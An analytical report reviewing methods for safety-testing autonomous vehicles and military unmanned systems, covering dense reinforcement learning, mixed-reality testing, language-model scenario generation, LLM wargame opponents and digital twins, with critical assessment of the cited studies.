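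In 2023, Feng, Sun and colleagues described, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, a way to test vehicles in dangerous situations and still estimate how often crashes would happen in normal traffic. Most of the team worked at the University of Michigan, and Feng had moved to Tsinghua. They started with simulated traffic modelled on records of real driving. They then made selected drivers do something dangerous at selected moments, and corrected the results for how unlikely those moves were.

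The correction is a standard technique called importance sampling. Let *P(x)* be the probability of a sequence of events *x* in ordinary traffic and *q(x)* its probability in the test. Each crash then counts as

*W(x) = P(x) / q(x)*

of a crash, and the estimated crash rate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of trials. For example, if a sharp cut-in happens once in 10,000 ordinary encounters and once in 10 test encounters, its weight is 0.001. If 1,000 trials produce 100 cut-ins and 20 crashes, the estimated rate is 20 × 0.001 / 1,000, or 2 in 100,000. An ordinary simulation would see one such crash in 50,000 encounters on average.

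It is difficult to teach the simulated drivers when to make a dangerous move. Reinforcement learning trains a program by rewarding it for good outcomes, but most driving is uneventful, so the program has very little to learn from. The team therefore deleted the uneventful moments and joined the critical ones together, using an estimate of crash risk over a short period, such as the next second, to tell them apart. In one comparison, this removed 99.3 per cent of the time steps. A program trained on the remaining steps learned to cause crashes, in one case by surrounding the test car with three others, while a program trained on all the data made no progress.

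The savings are large. To estimate a crash rate *p* to within 30 per cent, with 90 per cent confidence, ordinary random testing needs about

*n = (1.645 / 0.3)² / p ≈ 30 / p*

trials. One simulated car in the study crashed in 1.58 of every 10 million ordinary runs, each 400 metres long, which gives about 190 million trials. The new method needed 91,000 on average, roughly 2,100 times fewer. Feng and colleagues also ran about 234 million ordinary simulations as a check. After weighting, the two methods agreed, within the precision of the experiment, on the types of crash and their severity.

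The team then tested a real car, a Lincoln running open-source driving software, among simulated traffic on two tracks in Michigan. The estimate took about 156 tests on the highway track and 117 on the urban one to reach the precision that ordinary testing would reach in 25 million and 21 million, a speed-up of more than 100,000 times. The figures for ordinary testing must have been calculated, since nobody drove a real car through 25 million tests, but the calculation is sound if the simulated traffic is realistic.

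The team calls its estimate unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the result from the simulated ordinary traffic, which may itself differ from real traffic. Like the predictive vehicle in the digital quadruplets, the method gives no weight to events missing from the records, such as a car driving the wrong way up a slip road. The study concentrated on moving vehicles and the shape of the road, and left other factors, such as weather, to later work. Simulated cars reflect no light, so the real car's software has to receive information about them in some other way. The track tests are therefore better evidence of how the car makes decisions than of how well it detects its surroundings.

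Parallel testing and dense reinforcement learning both search for hard cases in simulation and run them with a real vehicle. Feng and colleagues list the 2019 system among earlier scenario-based approaches, including some of their own, that work mainly for short stretches of driving with few other road users. Their 2023 method allows continuous drives, and they simulated trips of up to 25 kilometres. But they did not use the track results to rewrite the test tasks, so the speed-up they reported does not measure the full parallel-testing loop.

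The method has remained influential, and *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) cites dense reinforcement learning as a way to actively expose failures. Tsinghua University's *Accelerated crash tests for autonomous vehicles* suggests that the method could also help test drones, but says it is unclear how far national authorities will accept it in place of real-world tests.

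### People as a source of surprises

Simulated drivers that learn from records may not reproduce unusual behaviour well. *From Optimizable to Interactable* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI-generated hard cases suffer from hallucinations and do not accurately reproduce unpredictable human behaviour. The Tsinghua team proposes a framework called IMPACT that lets people interfere with a test while it runs. It is meant for systems in which vehicles cooperate with roadside equipment such as cameras and traffic lights.

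IMPACT extends the digital twin, which normally contains a virtual copy of each real car. It also allows virtual cars with no real counterpart, which interact directly with real ones. If a real car brakes, a virtual car behind it brakes too. People wearing a mixed-reality headset can drop an obstacle into the road, make a car break down or switch off a roadside sensor. Others can drive cars from simulators or draw by hand the speeds a car should follow.

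The team built a 1:14 scale prototype on a nine-by-five-metre table and tested a line of eight cars, some physical and some virtual. People drove four of them from simulators, and the other four used cooperative adaptive cruise control, in which cars share data to keep a steady distance. An operator chose when the leading car braked. The automated cars smoothed out the resulting changes in speed, whereas the human drivers reacted late and overcorrected. Some cars collided, but the collisions damaged no hardware because physical and virtual cars alternated in the line.

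This is a useful demonstration of safety and is probably cheap to repeat, but the surprises were fairly modest. The team had fixed the braking pattern in advance, so the operator chose only when it started. The leading car slowed from about 10 kilometres an hour to 1 at 0.28 metres per second squared, which takes nine seconds and is gentle for an emergency. The human drivers' reactions were less predictable and are the best evidence for the idea.

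IMPACT also translates gestures into commands through a predefined table, and its server checks for impossible speeds and abrupt jumps in steering. Those checks protect the equipment but also limit what people can invent. Dong and colleagues did not compare how many new faults people and an algorithm each found, so their claim that the two approaches complement each other is plausible but untested. It is also not obvious how to weight an operator's unexpected action the way dense reinforcement learning weights a cut-in, because nobody knows how often that action would happen on a road. *VP-AutoTest* (2025), another platform that mixes physical and virtual road users, relies on adversarial testing to find faults faster.

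### From the road to the battlefield

An unmanned military lorry carrying supplies on public roads in peacetime faces the same cyclists and junctions as a civilian one, so all these methods should work for it with little change.

Several parts of parallel testing should also carry over to combat. Testers could draw a semantic diagram for a supply run under fire, linking the run to tasks such as getting through smoke and to abilities such as telling a person from a dummy. They could run a real vehicle against virtual enemies, which is safer and cheaper than using real ones, and feed the results back into the simulator and the test plan.

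The first problem in testing combat vehicles would be the lack of traffic rules. Those rules usually determine what a car should do at a junction, so a computer can score thousands of trials without human help. Whether a combat vehicle should stop for something shaped like a person depends on its orders, the danger of waiting and the chance that it is a real person. Commanders and lawyers would have to settle those questions before anyone could mark a trial as a pass or a fail, and they may not agree.

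A bigger problem is that China has no record of combat comparable to the driving records used to test intelligent vehicles, and in the exercises it does record, its own troops play the enemy. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, tried a forerunner of the dense-learning method in simulation, using a database of 34.9 million miles driven by 2,842 vehicles. They used only the dry-weather, daytime motorway driving, which included about 14,000 lane changes. Researchers can also check simulated traffic against real traffic. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* reports 1.25 crashes per 10,000 kilometres at a simulated roundabout, against 1.21 at the real one, and checks the types and severity of crashes against police reports from 2016 to 2020. Qian, Xu and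 colleagues (2026), in *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems*, select test cases from the largest study of ordinary driving.

More data would help with that, but not with an opponent who adapts. Suppose an unmanned vehicle fails in 10 per cent of encounters with dummies and in 0.1 per cent of other encounters. If testers assume the enemy uses dummies in 1 per cent of encounters, they will estimate a failure rate of about 0.2 per cent. If the enemy notices the weakness and uses dummies in 80 per cent of encounters, the rate rises to about 8 per cent, although the vehicle has not changed. Ordinary drivers also respond to self-driving cars, and a few may bully them, but they do not usually organise to make them crash.

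The two settings therefore call for different measures. On the road, testers can average the failure rate *f(x)* over ordinary traffic:

*R = Σ P(x) f(x)*

In combat, *P* depends on the tactic *t* that the enemy chooses, so a cautious tester would want the worst result over all the tactics the enemy could use:

*R = maxₜ Σ Pₜ(x) f(x)*

This is too pessimistic if the enemy has few dummies or does not know about the weakness. It also covers only the tactics that testers have thought of. Still, it makes clear that the useful half of dense reinforcement learning for the military is the search for failures. That search carries over fairly well, because a simulated enemy can learn to beat a vehicle much as a simulated driver learns to hit one. Testers cannot use the weighting, because there is no stable *P(x)* to put in it. They could report that the vehicle fails one time in ten against a given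 tactic, but they could not turn that into a failure rate for a war.

Two technical shortcuts also look weaker in combat. The 2021 method assumes that only a few road users matter in most crashes, citing American figures that 91.5 per cent of fatal traffic injuries in 2018 occurred in crashes involving one or two vehicles. In a fight between swarms, the outcome may depend on dozens of machines at once. The 2023 method identifies critical moments by looking only a short time ahead, which suits collisions. In combat, a vehicle that reveals its position may be destroyed as a result an hour later, and a training program that kept only the moments just before the loss would leave out the mistake.

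IMPACT's approach may be the most promising of the three for finding combat failures, because people can adapt in ways that no recorded data contains. Military testers would have to change it, though, because the Tsinghua operators were not trying to win and most of their options came from a predefined list. A useful opposing team would need a reason to beat the vehicle, time to study it between runs, and permission to use tactics unknown to the test's designers.

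## Test scenarios written by generative models

Parallel testing needs a steady supply of new test tasks. A driving simulator reads each scenario from a file, which can be written in a standard language such as OpenSCENARIO 2.0. An engineer who already knows what should happen in the scenario needs two to three hours to write the file, and more time to debug it in the simulator, according to *Simulation Test Scenario Generation for Autonomous Driving Based on Large Language Models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025).

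Since 2023, Chinese developers have been using generative models to write test scenarios. These programs learn from large collections of text, images or recordings and produce new material of the same kind. A large language model writes text, which can include a scenario file. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it step by step until a picture or a traffic layout remains. A world model predicts how a scene will develop.

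GAIA-1, an early world model that the British company Wayve announced in June 2023, makes driving videos from text, earlier video and driving actions. It turns these inputs into tokens, or small coded units, and predicts the next token, as Lv, Qi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Current status and future prospect of integrated simulation platform for autonomous driving*. Language models work in much the same way. Huawei followed in September 2023 with driving models based on its Pangu model, including one that generates scenes, as Chen, Guo and Li (2025) report in *Application of Artificial Intelligence Models in Intelligent Connected Vehicles*.

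### From a sentence to a scenario file

Saimo Scenario is a language-model pipeline that Chen, Li and colleagues developed with the Beijing simulation company Saimo. An engineer might type that the test car is travelling at 60 kilometres an hour in the left lane and that a lorry cuts in from the right after five seconds. The language model turns this into a short structured description, which a separate program, a parser, converts into an OpenSCENARIO 2.0 file for the simulator.

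An ordinary language model is not much use for this. The team told DeepSeek-7B, a model with about seven billion parameters, that a lorry ahead had suddenly forced a lane change to the right on a snowy city road. It replied with advice on driving safely in snow. The team therefore trained the model further with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to them. If *W* is a table of weights with *d* rows and *k* columns, the adapted model uses

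*W + BA*

where *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns. The team set *r* to 8. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096, that means learning about 66,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, which makes training possible on a single graphics card.

The structured description covers the road and its signs, the vehicles and people on it, and the weather and time of day. It is compact because an earlier version, built on LLaMA2-7B, had a limit that the team put at 2,048 tokens, and complex scenario files often exceeded that.

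The training set had 10,348 examples. The team drew on recorded driving, reconstructed accidents and hazards that engineers had worked out in advance. They also used a language model to vary the wording, for example by swapping in synonyms or translating sentences into another language and back. This probably helps the system understand engineers who phrase things differently, but rewording the description of a cut-in does not create a new traffic scenario.

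The team compared three base models on 3,274 further examples using BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how closely a generated text matches a reference answer. All three models scored 99.89 out of 100 on BLEU, so the team chose the fastest, DeepSeek-7B, which took 0.53 seconds per scenario. The high scores show that the models had learned the format, but they are weak evidence that the scenarios make good tests, because a model that departed from the reference answer to write a more revealing scenario would score lower.

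### What the parser can and cannot catch

For the lorry on the snowy road, the trained model produced a city road with an 80 km/h limit, a crossroads and a ban on U-turns, none of which the engineer had mentioned. It put the test car in the middle lane and the lorry ahead, apparently in the right-hand lane (the printed word looks like a misprint), and had the lorry change lanes to the right. If the lorry does start in the right-hand lane, it moves away from the test car and may leave the road, so the scenario would test the car very little.

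The parser has rules for some errors of this kind, including impossible lane changes. If a car is doing 200 km/h where the limit is 120, the parser looks up the limit on the map and changes the speed to 120. If a vehicle is facing the wrong way on a one-way road, the parser turns it round. Chen and colleagues present these rules as a remedy for hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce false or nonsensical statements.

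The rules work well when the model has made a mistake, but the parser also overrides speeds and directions that the engineer asked for. Real drivers do speed, and a few drive the wrong way, so the parser can remove the danger that a test was meant to include. It would be safer for the parser to flag the conflict and let the engineer decide.

Other errors break no traffic rule. Suppose a generated lorry is travelling at 80 km/h on snow and stops in two seconds. Its speed, direction and lane are all legal, but it is slowing at 11.1 metres per second squared. Tyres can manage at most about

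*a = μg*

where *μ* is the friction between tyre and road and *g* is 9.8 metres per second squared. With *μ* at 0.3, a reasonable value for packed snow, the limit is about 2.9. None of the parser's published rules would catch this. A simulator with a good tyre model might refuse to brake the lorry so hard, but one that simply moves other traffic along a set path would play the scene as written. The test car might then fail a test that no car could face in reality.

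Saimo's own engineers rated how much sense the scenarios made, giving scores of 8 to 10 out of 10. In another trial, 18 Saimo engineers used the system and rated it well for efficiency and suitability. Chen and colleagues call this third-party evaluation, although one of them works at Saimo. They also report that building a scene now takes little more than ten seconds instead of two hours. That saving is believable, and Saimo Scenario is a working prototype. But its published examples are a pedestrian crossing the road, a slow cyclist and a bus cutting in. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the system cannot yet generate extreme scenarios and has not solved the problem of coverage, which they attribute to the limited size and range of their training data.

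### Situations that have never happened

*Parallel Driving with Big Models and Foundation Intelligence in Cyber–Physical–Social Spaces*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), argues that generative models can supply rare events, and even traffic situations that have never occurred, so that vehicles can prepare for them. Fei-Yue Wang, who proposed ACP, is one of the authors. In ACP's terms, digital twins and generated scenes make up the artificial system, computational experiments train and test driving models in it, and the most promising models go into real vehicles.

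The paper proposes this architecture but reports no experiment with it. Because large models can hallucinate, the design includes a module that checks a model's output against safety and comfort limits before the vehicle carries out a command. The module could help if a model told a car to swerve into a wall, but it would not reveal whether a generated test scene was realistic. It checks driving decisions, which can be sensible even when the scene is impossible.

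### Questions instead of test cases

Language models can also help engineers search recorded drives. In *Query as Test*, Yao, Guo and colleagues (2025) propose replacing fixed test cases with logical queries. An engineer asks whether the car broke a particular rule anywhere in the data, rather than whether it passed a particular case. The team includes Li Li and Fei-Yue Wang, who helped develop parallel testing.

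The method turns recordings into facts with times attached, such as a car's position or the moment a brake light came on. In one example, a car must start braking within 0.5 seconds of the brake lights ahead coming on, if the time to collision is under 3 seconds. Time to collision is the gap divided by the closing speed. The car breaks the rule at time *t* if

*it is following another car at t, that car's brake lights come on at t, TTC(t) < 3, and it does not brake between t and t + 0.5*

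With a gap of 20 metres and a closing speed of 8 metres a second, the time to collision is 2.5 seconds. If the car brakes 0.7 seconds after the lights come on, a logic program reports the violation and the facts behind it.

The language model translates ordinary questions into this form. For example, it might translate "Does the car merge cautiously?" into a requirement that the time to collision with the car behind be at least 3.5 seconds. The logic program then checks the data, so the same query on the same data always gives the same answer. This division of labour is sensible, but someone still has to check the translation. Even the team's published braking rule has a flaw. It counts only pedal presses after the lights come on, so a careful driver who had started braking a fifth of a second earlier would fail it.

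Yao and colleagues ran 20 queries on each of 30 driving scenarios. Their system succeeded in 97.0 per cent of cases, compared with 84.5 per cent for a language model working alone, 49.7 per cent for a system that retrieved relevant text descriptions, and 9.2 per cent for an ordinary database. The database comparison looks unfair, because the database scored zero on the basic queries, including whether the car exceeded 30 miles an hour, which a competent database query can easily answer. The lead over the language model is more informative, although the team wrote both the scenarios and the queries. The system detected only about 90 per cent of violations, and Yao and colleagues say that scaling it up to industrial quantities of data remains the main technical problem.

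They also suggest changing a rule after the event without rerunning the simulation, for instance to check whether harder braking would have prevented a collision. That might work for the next half-second. Over a longer period, the driver behind would have reacted to the harder braking, and the recording does not contain that reaction.

For unspecified behaviour, the most useful feature is that engineers can run new queries on old recordings. If they become concerned about camouflage nets after a trial, they can search for them without driving the route again. This works only if the recording identifies the nets in some way, so a search will miss nets that the sensors logged as bushes.

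*Preliminary exploration of test data analysis technology for intelligent system* (Jin and Bao, 2026) proposes using language models to analyze data from tests of military intelligent systems. The models would be combined with causal inference, a set of methods for distinguishing what caused a result from what merely accompanied it. The paper outlines an overall architecture and lists key technologies. It was submitted in January 2024 and published in May 2026, a long delay in a fast-moving field.

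### Combat scenarios from text

Proposals in this area are easily mistaken for military programmes. In January 2024, the *South China Morning Post* reported that a Chinese military laboratory had connected its AI to commercial language models. Shares in Baidu, whose model the report named, fell 11.5 per cent in Hong Kong the following Monday. Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* (2024) found no military AI and no experiment on Baidu's model in the Chinese journal paper behind the report.

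More recent papers by military authors describe systems that they have built. A combat scenario, or 想定, sets out the forces, their tasks and the conditions in which they fight, and a simulation needs all this as structured data. *Design and Implementation of Scenario Generation Based on Large Language Model* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2025), from the Army Academy of Armored Forces and several PLA units, describes a system that can either retrieve existing scenarios and use them to write a new one, or convert a written scenario into simulation data. The team reports that practical use made scenario generation more efficient and scenarios easier to reuse. Reported use is better evidence than an architecture diagram, but the abstract gives no figures.

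Two of the same researchers led a review of the field, *A Review of Intelligent Generation of Combat Simulation Scenarios* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025), and then a more detailed method for army tactical scenarios. The method, in *An Automated Generation Method for Combat Simulation Scenarios* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), works as follows:

1. A language model divides the written scenario into blocks by meaning.
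2. Software agents extract the simulation elements from each block and link them in a knowledge graph, a network of things and the relations between them.
3. A search program uses the graph to match the data with templates for parts of a scenario.
4. The system fills in the parts in parallel, and the language model joins them into a complete scenario.

On one test set, the method was faster than the alternatives and got more of the elements right. An element appears to count as right if it matches the written scenario, which is what a staff officer wants when converting a plan. The method adds little variety, because a tactic missing from both the text and the templates will probably be missing from the simulation too.

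Accidents during take-off and landing on aircraft carriers are rare, so flight-deck commanders have few to learn from. *Intelligent simulation and decision support for abnormal carrier-based aircraft takeoff and landing* uses language models to generate simulated incidents. Starting from a trigger, one model, supported by a knowledge base, suggests how the incident might develop. A second model, which simulates a commander, picks one development and discards unreasonable ones. The cycle repeats until the incident is complete. The researchers produced full incident histories this way and intend them as training cases. The same approach could supply test scenarios, but the filter might discard unusual but possible sequences of events.

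GMT8 Press' *Military simulation major breakthrough!* (2025) relays a claim that Fu Yanfang's team at Xi'an Technological University can generate 10,000 possibilities in 48 seconds, while a commander would take 48 hours to arrange a scenario. The team's rate works out to 4.8 milliseconds per possibility, whereas Saimo's small model would need almost an hour and a half to write 10,000 driving scenarios one after another. The Xi'an team may have used many computers, or a program may have varied the numbers in a few scenarios that the language model wrote, in which case the 10,000 possibilities would be much less varied than they sound.

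### Opponents that learn from defeat

A combat test also needs an enemy. In *Decision Technology Based on Large Language Model for Wargame*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), mostly from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, used a language model to play a large two-sided computer wargame. The model assigned tasks to groups of units and then broke these down for each unit. The groups could request support from one another. After a defeat, the model wrote down what had gone wrong and used its notes in later games, without retraining. In one lost game, its vehicles drove ahead of the infantry into an ambush. After several more rounds, they followed the infantry instead.

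On a fixed map, the system won 81.0 per cent of its games against three existing AI players, compared with 63.0 per cent for RDAgent, another AI player. Its win rate fell to 74.4 per cent without cooperation between groups and to 78.0 per cent without its memory. The win rates against individual opponents are all even-numbered percentages, which would fit 50 games against each opponent on each side, or 300 in all. If so, the lead over RDAgent is too large to be luck, but the three points gained from memory could easily be luck. The system also won between 76 and 80 per cent of its games on each of three maps.

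These results matter for testing because the system changed its tactics after a defeat, as a useful opposing team would. But Wang, Zhao and colleagues tested the system as a player and did not use it to find faults in equipment. A strong player is also not necessarily a realistic enemy. The system can make only the moves that the game allows, so it could not set out dummies unless a programmer had included them.

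Testers should probably use several models as opponents, because a vehicle that beats one model's cautious enemy might still lose to another's reckless one. Yan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), at the National University of Defense Technology, had language models write plans of action for a battle scenario called Tiger Claw. The plans matched the commander's intention, but different models wrote them in different styles, which could affect the outcome.

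Chen and Chu (2024) argue in *Large Language Models in Wargaming* that older AI systems adapt poorly to unforeseen developments in a wargame and that language models can offer more creative strategies. They also warn that language models have robustness problems of their own.

### How far generation widens coverage

Generators can certainly produce more combinations than an engineer would write by hand. Chen, Li and colleagues give examples of the words in their structured language: four kinds of road, six actions, four kinds of weather, and day or night. Those words alone describe

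*4 × 6 × 4 × 2 = 192*

scenarios with one other road user, and 1,152 with two. Some of these will be combinations that no engineer had thought to try. But a simple program could list all 1,152 without a language model, and neither the program nor the model could write about an object for which the language has no word.

The better argument for language models is the breadth of their training text. Driving records may contain no camouflage nets, but a general model has been trained on text about them and could generate a scenario in which one blows across a track. That would help with factors that nobody listed. To test the scenario, the structured language still needs a word for the net, and the simulator needs a model of how it looks, moves and wraps round an axle. If either is missing, the parser may leave the net out or replace it with something familiar.

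Training a general model on one company's scenarios may also make it less inventive, since the training rewards answers that resemble those scenarios. Test teams could use a general model without this training to suggest hazards, have people pick the credible ones, and then build the parts the simulator lacks. This would be slower than generating scenarios automatically, but it could widen the range of scenarios.

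World models avoid part of this problem because they generate images directly and need no library of objects. A video generator could show a net blowing across a track even if no programmer had modelled one. But a convincing video can be physically wrong. The net might pass through a fence, or its image might not match what the vehicle's lidar would detect. Lv and colleagues find that driving simulators still do not model consistency between sensors well enough, that extreme scenarios depend on custom work, and that most platforms lack common evaluation measures. They recommend building physical laws into the generators and combining learned knowledge with numerical models.

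Most of the checks proposed in these papers remove bad scenarios, using traffic rules, a knowledge base or a second model to assess what is reasonable. These checks make the remaining scenarios more believable, but they cannot add missing ones, and a strict check may reject events that are merely unfamiliar. For example, a program with no examples of either event would flag both a vehicle driving the wrong way and a lorry stopping impossibly fast on snow as errors, although only the lorry breaks the laws of physics. Testers could therefore let the program reject physically impossible scenarios and have a person review those that are only strange.

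## Digital twins as test instruments for equipment

A scenario file describes the road, the weather and the other traffic. To run it, a simulator also needs a model of the vehicle under test, and several Chinese teams propose using a digital twin as that model. The definition matters because engineers apply the term loosely to almost any detailed simulation.

### One vehicle and four kinds of model

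According to *A Survey on AI-Driven Digital Twins in Industry 4.0*, NASA described a digital twin as a simulation that uses physical models, sensor updates and fleet history to mirror the life of its physical counterpart. Banerjee, Chakravarthy and colleagues later tried to settle what the term means for American defence testers in *Digital Twin* (2024). They found that most definitions share three features: a twin is a digital model, it represents one specific physical object, and it changes as the object changes. A specific object here means an individual ship or aircraft, identified by its hull or tail number.

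A digital twin differs from a digital shadow, which receives data from the machine automatically but sends nothing back without human help. In a full twin, data flow automatically both ways, so engineers can try a change on the model and then apply it to the machine. Testers may not want the model to send data back, because this could alter the machine during a trial. For testing, a digital twin needs one identified physical object, a model of it, and data that keep the two aligned.

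The table compares a twin of one unmanned vehicle, number 7 in its unit, with three other models that testers might use.

| Model | What it represents | Why it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Design model | Every vehicle of the type, as drawn | An engineer revises the design |
| Ordinary simulator | A typical vehicle on a virtual track | A programmer edits the software or its settings |
| ACP artificial system | A plausible world with the vehicle, its operators and an invented enemy | Researchers try other assumptions, or the real system behaves differently |
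| Digital twin | Vehicle number 7, with its worn tyres and current software | New measurements arrive from number 7 |

A braking test shows what the measurements add. A vehicle travelling at speed *v* stops in about

*d = v² / 2μg*

with *μ* for friction and *g* for gravity, as in the example of the lorry on snow. If the design model assumes a *μ* of 0.5, a vehicle doing 10 metres a second should stop in 10.2 metres. Suppose number 7 takes 12.8 metres. The twin's *μ* then falls to 0.4, and its predicted stopping distance from 15 metres a second rises from 23.0 metres to 28.7. That is enough to turn a pass into a collision.

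The correction is right only if the tyres caused the difference. If wet ground caused it, the engineers have wrongly attributed the effect to the vehicle, and the twin will brake too gently on dry ground. They could check by repeating the test on a surface whose grip they know.

Test and evaluation usually has to judge a type of vehicle, but an accurate twin of one vehicle may poorly represent another of the same type. Testers would need twins of several vehicles, or evidence that one twin works for others. *Digital twin system Dependability test and evaluation method* (2025), a standard from the Chinese simulation society 中国仿真学会, includes such evidence among its measures. Twins seem better suited to in-service assessment, where individual vehicles have histories and supply data during ordinary work.

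China Daily (2026) uses "digital twin" in the looser sense, for a simulation of the Chinese Space Station Survey Telescope. Scientists spent six years building the simulation, which generates the images the telescope should produce. It helps them find errors while the hardware is still on Earth, but they cannot yet have corrected it using observations from orbit.

### A satellite and its parallel experiments

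In *Digital Application of Equipment System Test and Evaluation Based on Digital Twin* (2024), Dang, Yu and Yang of the Beijing Institute of Tracking and Telecommunications Technology propose combining digital twins with parallel experiments (平行试验, which their English abstract also translates as "parallel tests"). They focus on 装备体系, or sets of equipment that work together, and argue that trials with real equipment are increasingly inadequate for evaluating complex equipment.

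Dang and colleagues compare the characteristics of the two techniques and then merge them. *Digital twin technology of weapon equipment system* (Hu and Bai, 2023) and *Digital Twins and Parallel Systems* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) also treat twins and parallel systems as distinct. The main difference, which follows from the definitions, is that a twin is good for estimating the present condition of its one real counterpart, while parallel experiments start from that condition and explore many things that have not happened. The twin is suited to estimation because data from the real object limit what the model may contain.

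For example, suppose engineers use telemetry, the measurements a satellite sends to the ground, to set the twin's battery at 88 per cent of its original capacity. They could then combine three lengths of eclipse with four workloads and run each combination 50 times with random equipment faults, for 600 runs. If the battery runs dangerously low in 30 of them, all at the heaviest workload, they could try that workload in orbit for a few minutes at a time and update the twin with the measurements. The twin lets the runs start with the battery in its current condition rather than new, and the runs let engineers study workloads the satellite has not yet had.

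With a satellite as their example, Dang and colleagues design a digital architecture around a library of models for test and evaluation. They use two typical test scenarios to check how reliable and credible the models are. The resulting data are meant to help plan later missions in orbit and evaluate the satellite's performance. The abstract does not describe the scenarios or give an error figure. The study is best read as a worked design with an initial check of its models, not as evidence that the combined method finds more faults than either part alone.

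In *Multi-granularity Comparision and Modification of BeiDou Satellite Digital Twin Model*, Lei, Li and Dong (2022) compared a satellite's digital twin with real telemetry from BeiDou M5, one of China's navigation satellites. They divided the twin into levels of detail, corrected it level by level from coarse to fine, and report good results.

The finer levels matter because errors can cancel out. Suppose a model has solar panels producing 1,050 watts and equipment using 950, while the real figures are 1,000 and 900. Both leave 100 watts to charge the battery, so comparing only that figure would not reveal the errors. They would appear only when the satellite switched some equipment off or lost sunlight.

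Satellites suit digital twins fairly well because they send back measurements throughout their lives and well-understood physics governs most of what happens to them. An unmanned vehicle encounters mud, dust, people and other vehicles, and may measure few of them well.

### From assisting physical tests to replacing them

Tao Fei's group at Beihang University in Beijing has the most developed Chinese programme for using digital models in testing. Tao is known for describing a digital twin as having five parts: the physical object, its virtual counterpart, services, data and connections. In *D-ETV*, Tao, Gao and colleagues (2024) describe testing as developing in five phases, from wholly physical to wholly digital. The team includes people from the China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation and the aircraft maker COMAC.

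Tao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Theories and key technologies of digital experiment and validation for aerospace equipment*, apply the idea to aircraft and spacecraft. They propose five levels of maturity, named after what the digital test does for the physical one. For a new wing, the levels might work like this:

1. The digital test assists the physical one (以数辅实). Engineers use the model to decide where to glue strain gauges, but still run every physical test.
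2. It supplements the physical test (以数补实). The model covers conditions that the test rig cannot reproduce, such as a gust striking an iced wing.
3. The two merge (数实融合). They run together, with gauge readings correcting the model while the model estimates the strain between gauges.
4. The digital test leads (以数领实). Engineers run the programme on the model first and use the results to choose a smaller number of physical tests.
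5. The digital test replaces the physical one (以数替实).

The levels are useful because they make people state what they want a model to do. A project could be at different levels for different tests. After many earlier wings have bent as predicted, engineers might reasonably let a model replace a test of how far the wing bends under a moderate load, but still break a real wing to find its limit.

A team that stops physical testing at the fifth level loses the results it would use to check and correct its model, a problem the other levels avoid. Tao and colleagues' architecture goes from digital rehearsal to physical experiment to real use (数演-实验-真用), and data from real use could replace some of those results. But these data would provide little information about the load that breaks a wing, since pilots try never to reach it.

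*Aircraft Wing Digital Twin Model Validation Test Program Design* (2024) addresses how many physical tests engineers need to validate a twin. It uses a modified power prior, a statistical method that counts earlier data at a discount. In the simplest case, where engineers want to estimate an average, *n* physical tests and *n₀* earlier results are together worth about

*n + a n₀*

physical tests, where *a* lies between 0 and 1. If the earlier results are 100 simulated runs and *a* is 0.1, they save ten physical tests. If *a* is 0, they save none. The saving therefore depends heavily on *a*, and engineers who set it high because they already trust the twin would be assuming what the validation is supposed to find out. The study's example is the weight of a military aircraft's wing, with some of the data generated from the twin. Weight is an easy case, because anyone who doubts the model can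 put the wing on a scale.

In 2024 the group proposed ten applications, ranging from wind-tunnel experiments and reusable rockets to "digital battlefield decision verification". Engineers can compare a wind-tunnel model with a long record of measurements, but there is so little combat data that the battlefield application will probably stay at the first or second level for much longer. In *A multi-phase approach to digital-physical testing of aerospace systems*, Mi, Wang and colleagues (2025) extend the approach across ground inspection, low-altitude tests and experiments in orbit. Like the 2025 work on maturity levels, their paper proposes a framework, with lower costs and greater reliability as goals.

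### Twins of unmanned ground vehicles

A separate Beihang group around Wang Kunyu and Zhang Lin works on unmanned ground equipment. In *Research on Digital Twin System Platform Framework and Key Technologies* (2024), they and their colleagues argue that digital twins are harder to build because the equipment and the battlefield are highly dynamic, complex and uncertain. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Beijing Institute of Electronic System Engineering.

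The paper proposes a design for a platform that divides computing between the equipment, nearby "edge" computers and a distant cloud, and analyses the technologies the platform needs. In a typical arrangement, the vehicle would collect measurements, a computer in a command vehicle would run the twin, and a data centre would handle the heavier computing needed to retrain it. The connections should be manageable on a test range. In combat, radio jamming would cut the twin off from its data, so the platform would need a rule for how long anyone may rely on a twin that has stopped receiving updates.

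*A New Model for Digital Twins and a New Framework* (Chen and Wang, 2021), from the Academy of Army Armored Forces, adds control as a sixth part to Tao's five, then applies a model for groups of twins to unmanned ground platforms. The addition is sensible, since two vehicles with identical hulls and engines will behave differently if their control software differs.

### The decision software and the surroundings

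Most work on twins began with machines whose parts wear out, such as engines and machine tools. A twin of number 7 that contained only its hull, engine and tyres could predict how far the vehicle travels after it starts braking, but not whether the vehicle would brake for a bush.

The best model of number 7's decision software is the same program with the same learned weights, running on the same kind of computer, since a slower one might make a decision too late. Although this software is the hardest part of a learning vehicle to describe in equations, it is the easiest to duplicate in a twin because, unlike a tyre, it can be copied exactly. The copy should also include anything the vehicle has stored, such as a map on which it has already marked a track as blocked.

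Testers do not always have access to the software, and some vehicles keep learning after delivery. *Edge Continual Learning for Dynamic Digital Twins over Wireless Networks* (2022) considers a self-driving vehicle that changes its driving policy as its environment changes. Its twin is a neural network trained to imitate the vehicle. In each period, the vehicle uploads its sensor readings and decisions, and a nearby server retrains the network on them.

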